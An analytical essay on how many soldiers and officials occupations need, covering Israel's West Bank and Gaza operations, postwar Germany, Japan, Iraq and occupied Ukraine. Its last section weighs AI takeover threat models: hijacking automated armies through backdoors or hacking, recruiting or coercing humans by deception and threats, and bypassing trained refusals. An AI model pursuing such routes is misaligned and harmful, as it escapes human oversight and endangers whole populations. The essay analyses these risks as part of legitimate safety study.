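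Because battalions rotate, controlling the West Bank requires more soldiers than are deployed there at any one time. Before 2022, Ben Yishai reports, battalions alternated 17 weeks of duty with 17 weeks of training. At that pace, keeping 26 battalions in the West Bank takes 52. The army has filled much of the gap with reservists, and before the war began it planned to call up 66 reserve battalions in 2023. By 2025 it was short of 12,000 soldiers and only 60 to 70 percent of reservists in its battalions were reporting for duty, according to Ynetnews' *IDF calls up reservists as Israel bolsters security in West Bank*.

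The UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, counted 849 checkpoints, gates and other obstacles to movement in the West Bank in early 2025, up from 645 two years earlier. Of the 849, 94 were checkpoints staffed around the clock. If each had five people on duty at a time, and each position took five people to cover day and night, those 94 would need about 2,350 people. Most of the other obstacles are gates, earth mounds and blocks, which save labour without software because they stop everyone.

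Letting some people through takes more soldiers than closing a city off. When war with Iran began in June 2025, Israel closed off Palestinian cities. It lifted the closures after a mobilisation had increased the force by nearly 50 percent, and soldiers moved to inspecting traffic and watching village exits (Ynetnews' *IDF ramps up West Bank security, forms new division*). Facial recognition could make such inspections quicker, but soldiers still have to stop the cars.

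### Work that a list of Palestinians can't remove

Palestinian attacks in the West Bank fell by 78 percent in 2025, according to Israeli army figures in Ynetnews' *IDF reports falling Palestinian terror, rising risk of West Bank flare-up*. The army credited sustained operations, air strikes on armed groups and the soldiers who had stayed in the Jenin and Tulkarm refugee camps. ACLED's *Iron Wall or iron fist* reports that the army took those camps with a large force, helicopters and drones, and later added three more battalions. The fighting displaced more than 40,000 people.

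The number of battalions didn't fall along with the number of attacks, partly because soldiers had taken on other work. The government has approved about 40 new settlements, and the army says the populated area it has to protect has nearly doubled. The army is putting up more observation towers and radars, but still expects to need at least one more battalion for the settlements being rebuilt in the north. Armed squads of residents also do some of the guarding, and a count of soldiers doesn't include them.

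Settler violence also ties up troops. In August 2026 the army chief, Eyal Zamir, brought in two of Israel's best-known infantry brigades after settlers clashed with soldiers at a Palestinian village for nearly a week. The Wolf databases hold records only on Palestinians, so they cannot help identify those settlers, and the police arrested almost none of them.

### Gaza from the outside

Israel withdrew its soldiers and settlers from Gaza in 2005. Hamas took control two years later and governed about 2.2 million people by October 2023. Israel kept control of the airspace, the sea and most of the crossings, so the UN continued to regard Gaza as occupied. Israel watched the territory with drones and guarded the border with sensors and remote-controlled guns.

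Israel guarded the Gaza border with very few soldiers. With nobody on leave, the 1,500 troops there came to about 0.7 per 1,000 inhabitants of Gaza. But their job was to keep Gazans in, while Hamas policed the territory itself. When Hamas broke through the barrier on 7 October 2023, it faced only 400 combat soldiers and a dozen tanks, according to Benn. The West Bank had 21 or 22 battalions that day, so the soldiers whom the barrier had helped to free were not in reserve near Gaza.

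### Faster targets in the ground war

Israel called up more than 300,000 reservists after the attack, for Gaza and its other fronts, and sent several divisions into Gaza. If those divisions had 30,000 to 50,000 soldiers there at the peak, there were 14 to 23 soldiers for every 1,000 inhabitants. They were fighting rather than policing, so the ratio doesn't show how many soldiers an occupation would have needed.

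Software saved a great deal of work in choosing what to bomb. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six intelligence officers, that the Lavender targeting system scored Gazans by how closely their data, such as their phone contacts, resembled those of known militants. At one stage it had marked as many as 37,000 people. Another system, the Gospel, recommended buildings to bomb. A former army chief, Aviv Kochavi, said that intelligence staff had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a machine produced 100 a day in the 2021 war.

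Officers told Abraham that they often spent only about 20 seconds reviewing each target, mainly to check that the target was a man. At that speed, reviewing 37,000 people takes about 206 hours. Building the cases by hand would take more than 150 years of work if each one took an analyst a full working day. Much of the time saved came from checking less, even though officers knew from a sample that the system was wrong about 10 percent of the time, which would be 3,700 people on a list of that length.

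The army denies this account. It says that it doesn't use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. The denial and the testimony don't entirely contradict each other, since officers could skip a review that the rules require. The officers are more specific about how long they spent on each target, but the army hasn't released records that would settle the matter.

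A longer list of targets lets an air force bomb more, but soldiers still have to search tunnels and hold road junctions. By April 2024 Israel had withdrawn most of its ground troops from Gaza, leaving roughly one brigade. Hamas fighters reappeared in places the army had left, and in May soldiers had to go back into Jabalia, in the north. For its attack on Gaza City in 2025, the army called up about 60,000 more reservists. The Israel Ministry of Defense's *This is the First Robotics War* claims that Israel deployed tens of thousands of autonomous systems, including drone swarms and ground robots. These systems may well have saved soldiers' lives, but the army was asking for more people while it used them.

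### Renting the machines

Systems on this scale need more computing power than the army has of its own. Al-Shabaka, a Palestinian policy network, says Israel's military uses the services of American companies including Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Palantir. It accuses the companies of complicity in genocide, a charge Israel rejects.

In August 2025 the Guardian reported with two Israeli outlets that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft data centres in Europe. The unit reportedly aimed to collect "a million calls an hour". If each call lasted two minutes, listening to them all would take more than 33,000 people at any moment, so software made possible a task that nobody would have assigned to people.

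Microsoft's review supported parts of the report. In September the company switched off some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, but kept its other contracts with the ministry. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had already moved the data out and planned to use Amazon instead. If so, Microsoft caused some disruption but didn't end the surveillance. A supplier's refusal would matter more if its rivals also refused, or if the army couldn't move its data in time.

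### Behind the Yellow Line

Under the ceasefire of October 2025, Israeli troops pulled back to the "Yellow Line", which initially left them holding just over half of Gaza. Almost all Gazans live on the other side, where Hamas still has police and fighters. Israel watches and strikes that side from the air and still uses remote guns, but it no longer relies on a fence. The Irish Times' *Israel’s latest defence strategy sees move to secure border areas* (2025) describes a policy, adopted after the Hamas attack, of keeping enemies from establishing themselves near Israel's borders.

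That policy needs soldiers in the strip of land as well as sensors around it. In July 2026 troops were still destroying tunnels on the Israeli side of the line. Israel hasn't published how many soldiers it keeps there, and even an exact number would be little help in estimating how many it takes to control 2 million people, because so few of them live under the army's direct control. Soldiers are also scarce. When Zamir sent more battalions to the West Bank in August, he warned that this could weaken the defences on the northern and southern borders.

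## Who runs an occupied country after the fighting stops?

Counts of soldiers and police leave out most of the people who keep an occupied country running. Judges settle disputes, registry offices record births and land sales, and tax offices collect the money for public services. Others run the water and power supply, distribute food, treat the sick, teach children, pay salaries and issue permits. These workers can easily outnumber a garrison. If 12 percent of the population is at school, roughly the share in Russia, and each teacher has 15 pupils, there are 8 teachers per 1,000 inhabitants. By comparison, Israel has fewer than 5 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants in the West Bank.

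### What the law requires

Article 43 of the Hague Regulations of 1907 requires an occupier to do all it can to restore public order and civil life, and to respect existing laws unless absolutely prevented. A common English translation says "public order and safety", but the French original refers to public life, which includes a community's social and commercial activity. Sassoli (2005) writes in *Legislation and Maintenance of Public Order and Civil Life by Occupying Powers* that the duty includes public welfare.

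The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 is more specific, requiring the occupier to provide food and medical supplies and keep hospitals working as far as its means allow. The occupier must also help schools function. Local courts and criminal law mostly stay in place. The occupier may dismiss officials, but it may not punish those who refuse to serve for reasons of conscience. It also may not move its own civilians into the territory. The convention therefore relies heavily on local people to run these institutions.

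### How many foreign officials it took

The table counts officials sent by the occupier and leaves out garrison troops. The populations of the British zone and Iraq are approximate.

| Occupation | Foreign officials | Inhabitants | Officials per 100,000 | Who did the daily work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British zone of Germany, September 1946 | 25,381 | 22 million | 115 | German offices under British control |
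| American zone of Germany, 1945 | 12,000 | over 20 million | up to 60 | Americans at first, then German offices |
| Japan, 1948 | about 3,500 | 78 million | 4.5 | the existing Japanese state |
| France under German occupation | 1,500, plus 6,000 police | 40 million | 4, or 19 with police | the French state |
| Iraq, 2003 to 2004 | 1,000 to 2,000 | 25 million | 4 to 8 | what remained of the Iraqi ministries |

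Germany needed the most foreign officials because its government had collapsed. The Americans had planned to take over working ministries, but General Lucius Clay, who headed their military government, said this idea had "ceased to have reality" (HistoryNet). A minister told Parliament that Britain had planned for 42,000 staff and then cut the figure to 28,500 (Hansard, 1946).

These numbers fell as German offices reopened. By June 1946 the American teams in the field only observed and advised German agencies, according to the US Army's official history. The British staff shrank to 13,954 by January 1949 (Hansard, 1949). Germans took over much of the work. In one office, three American officers supervised more than 650 German clerks who were sending over a million death notices to soldiers' families.

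Nazi Germany governed western Europe with far fewer officials. The French figures come from the historian Tony Judt, through a magazine review quoted by Granneman (2006). In Denmark, the king, parliament, cabinet and courts all stayed in place at first (Military Wiki). Germany put France and Belgium under military administration and the Netherlands and Norway under civilian commissioners (EHRI, *General Introduction Part II*), but it relied on local civil servants everywhere.

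Their cooperation wasn't automatic. *Nationalism, Collaboration, and Resistance*, an article in *International Security*, argues that political rivalries within France and the international situation help explain why French nationalism didn't produce more resistance. In *Political Devolution and Resistance to Foreign Rule*, Ferwerda and Miller (2014) compared towns on either side of the line between the German zone and the zone governed by the French regime in Vichy. They found less resistance on the Vichy side and concluded that giving local people authority reduces resistance. Critics objected that the Germans had drawn the line to keep important railways on their side, so saboteurs would have had more to attack there whoever governed.

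### Why Japan worked with so few

Just before the occupation began, the American government decided to rule Japan through its existing institutions to save troops and resources, according to *America's Role in Nation-Building* (Dobbins, McGinn and colleagues, 2003). The bureaucracy, parliament and cabinet were intact and ready to cooperate. General Douglas MacArthur's headquarters, whose nine sections roughly matched the Japanese cabinet, sent its orders to the Japanese government. Small American teams in the 46 prefectures checked whether local officials carried them out. Only about a quarter of the 3,500 people at headquarters actively worked on the reforms.

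Japan's army and navy ministries, which were given new names, dismantled their own forces under American supervision. About 7 million men were in uniform at the surrender, and the armed forces had ceased to exist by the end of 1945.

Japan also had a purge, but it began four months after the surrender and Japanese committees ran most of it. They screened 717,415 people and removed about 5,600 from their posts, according to the US Department of the Army's *Occupied Japan* (1948). The government also barred more than 190,000 people who held no office from taking one. This kept many wartime leaders out of power while leaving most of the administration in place.

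The occupation of Japan used many American troops, even though it used few American officials. About 355,000 American troops were there at the end of 1945, roughly a hundred for each person at MacArthur's headquarters when its staff was largest.

### How Iraq lost its administrators

Iraq had about as many foreign officials per inhabitant as Japan. American planners had expected to remove Saddam Hussein and his close associates and keep the rest of the administration. But when Paul Bremer arrived in Baghdad on 12 May 2003 to lead the Coalition Provisional Authority, the American-led occupation government, most officials had abandoned their offices. Looters had gutted 17 of the 23 ministries. The army and much of the police force had deserted.

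Bremer soon issued two orders that made it harder to bring these people back. One dismissed about 30,000 senior members of Saddam's Ba'ath party from public jobs, and the other dissolved the army. RAND's *Occupying Iraq* (2009) puts the authority's staff at about 2,000 on paper, with perhaps half in the country at any time, so the authority dismissed about 30 party members for every official it had in Iraq.

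The authority couldn't replace them. Washington never filled more than half of the authority's middle and junior posts, and most people in those posts stayed only three to six months. Too few of them spoke Arabic and knew the region. Outside Baghdad, the authority often had only one or two officials in a province. *Iraq Reconstruction* (2006), a review of the staffing problems, found that the American government had no organisation for such a task and no standard way of recruiting people for it.

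Bremer meant to let officials who had committed no abuses return to work. But he gave Iraqi politicians control of the process, and they had little interest in reinstating anyone. He later had to force them to rehire several thousand teachers.

The dissolved army was a more immediate danger. Its soldiers had taken weapons home, and the order did not provide for their pay. Former career soldiers began receiving payments about two months later. Together, the two orders antagonised the Sunni Arab minority, and an insurgency soon arose from within it.

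It's less clear how much of the disaster the dismissals caused. RAND points out that the disorder began before Bremer arrived, and considers failing to recall more soldiers quickly a worse mistake than formally dissolving the army. The authority kept the police, but they remained a serious source of insecurity for years. Keeping existing staff helps only if they are competent and willing to serve the new government.

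Services recovered faster than security. By September 2003 the authority reported that 90 percent of courthouses had reopened, though the justice system was far from fully working. Electricity production exceeded its pre-war level by October, then fell slightly below it because of insurgent attacks and the age of the grid. RAND blames the continuing blackouts mainly on higher demand, because the authority had stopped charging for power and Iraqis were buying refrigerators and air conditioners.

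Bremer couldn't simply have copied MacArthur, because Japan's government had surrendered and told its people to cooperate, while much of the Iraqi state had already collapsed. Still, the two occupations had similar numbers of foreign officials, which suggests that the condition of the local administration matters more than how many supervisors an occupier sends.

### Russian managers and Ukrainian teachers

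Russia wants to absorb the parts of Ukraine it occupies, so it has to replace Ukrainian institutions as well as run these areas. There seems to be no public total of the officials it has sent. *Russian textbooks, cadet classes and youth militia* (Shurmakevych, 2026) reports that Russia is imposing its curriculum on almost 2,000 schools with more than 582,000 children. If schoolchildren make up the same share of the population as in Russia, about 4.9 million people live in these areas.

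Russians hold many of the senior posts in occupied Ukraine. The Institute of Central Europe (2025) reports that Moscow sent officials from Russian regions to head local ministries, and that the average education minister lasted no more than 18 months. Sources quoted in Charter 97's *Kremlin-Appointed Officials Flee Occupied Regions Of Ukraine* (2025) say such officials see the work as a temporary "shift" and look for jobs back in Russia.

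Filling the lower posts takes many more people. At 15 pupils per teacher, the schools need about 39,000 teachers. Russia planned to bring in another 100 teachers in 2025, according to Goncharova in *Russia offers cash to teachers to Russify occupied Ukraine, report says*. That would fill about one post in 390, so most teachers almost certainly have to be local. In mid-2022 the occupation authorities offered teachers in the Kherson region $645 to $725 a month, more than the average wage in many Russian regions, and threatened those who refused to cooperate.

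Russia has also had difficulty recruiting for government offices. A programme to train Russian fighters for the administration in Zaporizhzhia found only 21 candidates, according to a Ukrainian government centre quoted in UNN's *Russians are training militants to work in occupation administrations*. The centre has an interest in making Russia look weak, but Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russia Rebuilding Occupied Ukraine for Extraction* describes Moscow offering higher pay and housing to doctors, teachers and officials who move to occupied areas, which also suggests a shortage. It also reports a plan to add 114,000 Russian residents by 2045. Human rights experts cited by Goncharova say that bringing in teachers and other workers this way violates the Geneva Convention's ban on moving civilians into occupied territory.

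### Permits as a means of control

Administration can also reduce the need for force. Israel's Civil Administration, a military body founded in 1981, handles many of the permits that Palestinians in the West Bank need to work in Israel, travel there for medical treatment, or build in the roughly 60 percent of the territory that Israel administers directly.

Israel can refuse or cancel permits, so workers who depend on them have a reason to avoid trouble even when no soldier is nearby. Israel can also punish many people at once. In June 2016, after two Palestinian gunmen killed four people in Tel Aviv, it suspended about 83,000 permits for Ramadan visits. A few officials can issue such an order, but soldiers at the checkpoints have to enforce it.

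Israel leaves most schools and clinics for Palestinians to the Palestinian Authority, the United Nations and charities. This lets Israel run the part of the administration that gives it control without employing the much larger number of people who provide services.

### What AI could take over

Current AI systems can do much of an administration's paperwork, but many of its workers spend most of their time on other tasks.

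| Work | What software can do | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | translate, summarise cases, draft rulings | hear witnesses, enforce rulings |
| Records and permits | check applications, issue documents | establish who someone is when papers are missing |
| Taxes and pay | calculate, transfer money, look for fraud | inspect businesses, collect from those who refuse |
| Food | forecast needs, plan deliveries | load, drive, guard and hand out supplies |
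| Water and power | monitor and control the network | repair pipes, pumps and lines |
| Health | help with diagnosis, keep records | nurse, operate, vaccinate |
| Schools | prepare lessons, tutor, mark work | look after the children |

Evidence from governments at peace suggests that savings from AI come slowly. In a British trial in late 2024, 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's AI assistant and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, about 6 percent of a working day. Newer systems can complete whole tasks, so the possible saving is now much larger. But *Government may need to rethink its search area in the hunt for AI savings* (Bolton and Ainsley, 2026) argues that automating contact with citizens saves British departments less than they expect, and that back-office work is more promising. Bolton and Ainsley are consultants in this field and have a commercial interest in redirecting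 such projects. In June 2026, the US health department was still planning a pilot to learn how its staff use more advanced AI and what it would take to deploy it across the department (Kelley, 2026, *HHS plans AI pilot for employees who need more than chatbots*).

AI translation would have helped Bremer's staff a great deal, since few of them spoke Arabic. Software could also have kept paying salaries after the payroll clerks went home, if the lists of employees had survived the looting. An occupier that captured intact digital records would depend much less on clerks, who could no longer stop the administration by resigning, but it would still need electricians and nurses.

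Automation can also produce mistakes that a local official would have caught. From 2015 Australia used software that calculated welfare debts by spreading people's annual income evenly over the year, although many had earned it in only a few months. The government wrongly demanded money from more than 400,000 people. They could complain to journalists and go to court, and the government eventually repaid them. People under occupation may have no safe way to report an error, so the occupier might not learn of it until people stopped cooperating.

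Replacing an occupation's foreign officials with software would save little manpower. If software had done all the work of MacArthur's headquarters in Japan, it would have freed about 3,500 people, or 1 percent of the American troops there at the end of 1945.

### An occupier that doesn't care

An occupier willing to break the law could avoid much of this work by closing schools, ending pensions and leaving the sick untreated. Nazi Germany did something similar in Poland. Hans Frank, who governed much of the country, wanted to cut its economy to the minimum needed for the "bare existence of the population", according to *Europe Under Occupation*. German forces took machines out of factories and murdered 60,000 Poles in the first wave of terror, which targeted educated people and potential leaders.

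Under this policy, the occupiers needed fewer Polish teachers but more Germans. Germans had to run the factories they hadn't stripped, and special units of soldiers and secret police carried out most of the killings.

Hungry people also produce less. In a 1945 telegram published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, an American official reported that coal output in the Ruhr, Germany's main mining region, depended on giving miners enough food, clothing and services to maintain their "strength and willingness to cooperate". The official added that some miners were by then receiving 2,800 to 3,500 calories a day. In Japan, MacArthur's headquarters released more than 3 million tonnes of food over two years, partly to prevent disease and unrest that could have endangered the occupation.

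An occupier that neglected the population would also lose tax revenue and much of the information it gets from ordinary records. Permits would be a weaker means of control, because people who have already lost their jobs and medical care have less to fear from losing a permit. An occupier that wanted only land or minerals, and brought its own workers, could accept most of these losses. It would still need people to maintain power, water and roads for its own use, and to guard this infrastructure against inhabitants with little left to lose.

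## How far does military automation remove the labour barrier to an AI takeover?

An occupier that automated its paperwork would still need electricians, nurses and guards. The labour barrier argument holds that an AI system trying to seize power would need them too, and that this need would stop it. Armies and police forces are now automating some of the work that the argument assumes people must do, so its strength depends on which work they automate and who controls the machines.

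### The argument in four steps

1. Seizing a society and keeping control of it takes an enormous amount of physical work, from fighting and guarding to mending power lines.
2. Machines can't do enough of that work, so a great many people have to.
3. An AI couldn't get that many people to work for it and keep them working.
4. Therefore an AI couldn't seize power and keep it.

Few writers defend all of this at once. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, debate when AI systems could keep themselves going if every human died. Lee supports the first two steps. He thinks machines may do 99 percent of many jobs and still need a person for the rest. If a resource comes from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine. He guesses that even a society run by AI would need tens of millions of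 human workers, and he puts the chance of AI doing without them within 20 years at less than 10 percent.

*A critique of AI takeover scenarios* gives the fullest defence of the third step. It argues that leaders such as Napoleon won followers through their presence and personal accomplishments, which an AI communicating by text or video would struggle to match. It also argues that a human front man would have power over the AI that relied on him, and that governments could freeze the money it used for bribes and blockade any territory it held. *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, in The New Atlantis, similarly describes an AI plotter as a villain too frail to do anything physical without accomplices.

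The philosopher Hannah Arendt made a related argument about human rulers. "No government exclusively based on the means of violence has ever existed," she wrote in a passage reprinted in Amor Mundi's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013). Even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers, and she thought only robot soldiers could change this. More than half a century ago, her *Reflections on Violence* (1969) also quoted a forecast that such robots would make human soldiers obsolete "within a very few years".

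### Are armies removing the barrier themselves?

One reply is that governments are building machines that would make the third step irrelevant. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes this case and is the subject of AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). Someone planning a coup today needs some soldiers to take part and others to stand aside. A robot force that obeyed one person would remove much of that need. It wouldn't have to be large, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army didn't intervene.

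This also weakens the first step, because a coup takes over a state that already works. If the police, teachers and engineers keep working after the coup, the new ruler doesn't need 20 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants. Whether they do depends partly on who they think has won. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) draws on research into coups to argue that visible signs of control and expected support influence whether military units comply. A small robot force might therefore achieve a lot by making resistance look hopeless.

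*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a slower process that doesn't require anyone to plan a coup. Governments can't treat their soldiers and police, or the people they come from, too badly, because the security forces could overthrow the government or let others do it. The public can also threaten revolt as a last resort. Automated forces weaken the first check, and better surveillance weakens the second.

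Both works are partly about humans using AI to gain or keep power, but an AI could benefit by taking control of the same machines. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a dictator could build a completely loyal robot army and police force, but also that someone else could take over the systems running them through hidden backdoors, insiders or a cyber-attack. A successful cyber-attack can give the attacker control of an enemy's weapons instead of just destroying them, so an AI that was good at hacking could acquire an army without recruiting or building one.

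Some governments have a strong motive to automate. Hill and Gerras argue that authoritarian rulers want autonomous weapons partly because their own soldiers might turn on them. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, worries about too few "fingers on the button". In Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10 million-drone army* (2026), he warns that one leader could in theory command ten million autonomous drones.

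Today's armies are a long way from removing the need for human labour. If each drone needed a crew of three to five, as Ukrainian FPV drones do, keeping ten million in the air at once would take 30 to 50 million people. Ukraine and Russia have both added drone troops without planning smaller armies.

Forecasts of robot armies have also tended to be premature. *Ghost in the Machine* (Ferguson, 2025) collects several. In 2014 the American general Robert Cone suggested that robots could replace a quarter of US troops by 2030. In 2017 the British analyst John Bassett predicted that the US military would have more combat robots than human soldiers by 2025. The US military had 1.28 million active personnel in 2024, and in mid-2026 the Pentagon was still waiting for most of its first 30,000 cheap attack drones. Ferguson argues that a war for survival between equally advanced countries would still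 require huge numbers of people. That may be true of such wars, but it applies less to a coup, in which most of the army might never fight.

The other reply is that the labour barrier never existed. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs could recruit human allies with money, threats, deception or promises of good treatment later, and could operate robots and weapons remotely. They also wouldn't have to govern anyone if they could kill people with engineered diseases or disable people's weapons. He calculates that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for a year, which would provide plenty of planners and persuaders. Karnofsky's argument answers the claim that an AI couldn't act at all, since Coefficient Giving's *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* notes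 that AI systems have already convinced some people to act for them. But convincing a few people is much easier than managing millions, and an AI that killed everyone would lose the workers who keep its power stations running.

### Brains or hands?

How much the labour barrier protects people depends on how much of the work must be done on site. Many of the people who run drones and surveillance cameras work at screens, and a capable AI could do their work without a robot.

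| Activity | Remote and mental work | Manual work |
|---|---|---|
| Small attack drones | piloting, navigating, choosing targets | fitting explosives, driving crews, digging bunkers |
| Large drones | flying, analysing video, planning missions | arming, refuelling and repairing aircraft |
| Ground robots | steering, planning routes | loading, freeing stuck machines |
| Adapting to the enemy | designing countermeasures, writing software | refitting drones, hanging nets |
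| Borders | watching screens, aiming remote guns | searching, catching intruders, mending fences |
| City surveillance | watching cameras, checking data, sending patrols | making arrests, installing and repairing cameras |
| Detention | keeping records, watching cells | searching, moving and feeding detainees |

In an FPV crew of five, the pilot, navigator and relay pilot (60 percent of the crew) do mostly mental work, while the explosives engineer and driver do mostly manual work. The share is similar for a Reaper orbit, where 135 of the 212 people (64 percent) have jobs other than maintenance. Both figures overstate how much of the work an AI could do. In a frontline FPV crew, for example, relay pilots also change batteries and everyone helps carry equipment.

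Controlling a population takes a much larger share of manual work. Urumqi had 1,000 people monitoring its cameras and an estimated 86,000 police, assistants and volunteers watching its neighbourhoods. An AI that took over all the monitoring would have replaced 1,000 people, little more than 1 percent of the number watching the neighbourhoods. It could also have taken over the data entry and the planning of visits, but people would still have had to make the visits.

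The division between mental and manual work may not last. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because remote jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation already require spatial reasoning and physical prediction. Cotra agrees that robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware, while Lee thinks the hardware is a serious problem too. If Cotra is right, progress in AI will shrink both columns of the table at about the same time, but if Lee is right, the manual column could remain for decades after AI has taken over the mental one.

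### What the remaining work does to the total

A simple formula shows why the manual share matters so much:

labour left = (1 − a) + a/s

Here *a* is the share of the work that machines take over in whole or in part, and *s* is how many times as much of that work each remaining person gets done. If *a* is 0.6 and *s* is 10, the labour left is 0.4 + 0.06, or 46 percent of the original. Even if *s* grows without limit, 40 percent remains, because the other tasks still take as many people as before.

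| Share automated (*a*) | Labour left, *s* = 2 | Labour left, *s* = 10 | Labour left, *s* without limit | Where the share comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 88% | 78% | 75% | Cone's forecast for 2030 |
| 0.60 | 70% | 46% | 40% | all the mental work in a drone crew |
| 0.95 | 53% | 15% | 5% | low end of Lee's long-run expectation |
| 0.99 | 51% | 11% | 1% | high end of Lee's long-run expectation |

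The old benchmark implies 800,000 soldiers and police for a country of 40 million. If machines did 60 percent of their work (*a* = 0.6), an occupier would still need at least 320,000 people, even if the machines needed no supervision. With 99 percent automation and no limit on how much automated work one person can supervise (*s*), the number falls to 8,000, which a determined group might be able to recruit or coerce. But if each supervisor can oversee only the work of 10 people (*s* = 10), 99 percent automation still leaves about 87,000. A takeover with very few people requires both almost complete automation and almost no human supervision of the machines.

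The same arithmetic explains much of the difference between Cotra's and Lee's views. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems, including those who run the mines, chip factories and power stations. She thinks the danger rises sharply once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, because a few coerced people or willing defectors could then keep the systems running. Going from 20 million people to 1,000 requires automating 99.995 percent of the work, whereas Lee's 99 percent would leave 200,000 people.

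Field evidence supports much lower values. Swarmer's software cut mission crews by two thirds, not counting the people who arm and repair the drones. Supply robots saved one Ukrainian unit at most about half of its porters, and South Korea's 73 percent cut in border guards is still a target. For drone units, 0.6 is therefore a reasonable upper estimate of the share of work AI could take over without better robots. No one has measured a comparable share for a whole army or an occupation, and for an occupation it is probably far lower.

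The formula also assumes that the amount of work stays the same, but it has often grown. When Reapers made surveillance cheaper, commanders asked for more of it, and in Xinjiang every alert created a new task for someone. If automation cuts the labour needed per unit of work to 46 percent but the work grows 2.2-fold, the total labour needed is about the same as before. An AI seizing power might avoid some of this growth by doing only what it needed to stay in control, much as a harsh occupier can close the schools instead of running them.

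### How good are robots with their hands?

According to AI Frontiers, the general-purpose methods that worked for language and vision also work well for handling objects, and language models already run robot arms and fly drones. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes. This supports Cotra's view that progress in AI carries over to robots. But a test in simulation can't show how often a real robot would break down or need charging, which are among Lee's main concerns.

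Google DeepMind's announcement *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) describes a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success. A factory is about as favourable as a workplace gets for a robot, because the floor is flat, the lighting is good, the parts are familiar and an engineer can step in when something goes wrong.

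Repairing a drone near the front takes many steps, often in mud or darkness, on a machine with damage nobody has seen before. Suppose a repair has 20 steps and any mistake ruins it. A robot that succeeds at each step 96 percent of the time would finish only 44 percent of repairs. To finish 90 percent, it would need to succeed at each step about 99.5 percent of the time. A robot that detects and corrects its mistakes would do better, but field repairs are harder than packing parts.

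Arrests are harder still because the person may run, hide or fight. The robot has to find them, tell them apart from their neighbours, restrain them and take them somewhere. A robot that drops a car part can pick it up again, but a failed arrest can leave someone dead or free to warn others. An AI willing to kill people could avoid some of these difficulties by threatening people with armed drones. Some would surrender and walk to a prison on their own. But the threat works only on people the drones can find, and a person or machine still has to search the prisoners for weapons.

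Robots also have to be cheap and durable enough to use in large numbers. Lee points to the difficulty of matching the human hand's many touch sensors and fine control, and to robots that run for an hour or two and need repairs after a few days. He expects the move from a good prototype to hundreds of millions of reliable machines to take 10 to 20 years. Cotra thinks the growth may already have started. If factories make 10,000 humanoids this year, roughly the number she uses, and double their output every year, they will have made about 10 million in ten years and 20 million in eleven. That would be a large workforce, unless the robots broke down every week and most of them were in repair shops.

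The main obstacle to better robotic manipulation seems to be data. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, cites a finding by the research group Epoch AI that the largest manipulation models are trained with only about 1 percent of the computing power used for leading AI models in other areas. More robots at work would provide more data, so progress could speed up quickly. In an abstract of *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) calls an AI population that can survive and grow without humans plausible within five to ten years, while Lee's median estimate is 50 years.

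Until robots can replace human workers, an AI would need people to do physical work, though it could supply the skill. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts a period in which AI directs large numbers of people doing physical work, before robots can run whole factories. Lee imagines workers with cameras and earpieces following an AI's instructions, perhaps a decade or more before robots can replace them. This would make it easier to find workers, because someone with no training could repair a pump with good enough instructions. It wouldn't much reduce the number of workers needed, and any of them could still refuse to follow the instructions.

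### Who can still refuse?

Soldiers sometimes desert, mutiny or ignore an order. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, saw a warning that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Protocol required him to report an attack, but he correctly judged the warning to be a false alarm. In an interview with Rodriguez, the defence analyst Paul Scharre asks what an AI would have done in Petrov's place. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether military AI can allow this kind of human disobedience, and suggests that countries may be safer if their enemies keep people in control of weapons.

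*War by Other Means*, an essay by the political scientist Severini (2026), describes draft-dodging, desertion and mutiny as "solved problems when robots predominate". But his examples show that other people gain the power to refuse. Google left Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone video, in 2018 after its employees protested. Elon Musk refused to let Ukraine use Starlink in waters near Crimea. Mechanics could have similar power. If the 77 people who maintain the aircraft for a Reaper orbit stop work, the orbit ends, even if software has replaced the orbit's other 135 staff.

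Automation can therefore reduce the number of people who have to obey long before it makes obedience unnecessary. A smaller group may have more power if it refuses to obey, but it is also easier to bribe, threaten or replace. Engineers at a few companies are a weaker check on a takeover than an army drawn from the whole population, since most people don't know them and can't influence them.

Refusal is an unreliable check even with human forces. Police in Xinjiang who tried to resign reportedly faced being sent to a camp, and many officials in occupied Europe kept working for the Germans. Soldiers can also refuse an AI only if they know it is giving the orders, and they may obey a convincing message sent from a commander's account. Machines could in principle refuse more reliably, since developers can train AI systems to reject illegal orders. But whoever controls the training can remove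 that safeguard, and an AI that had seized the system could bypass it.

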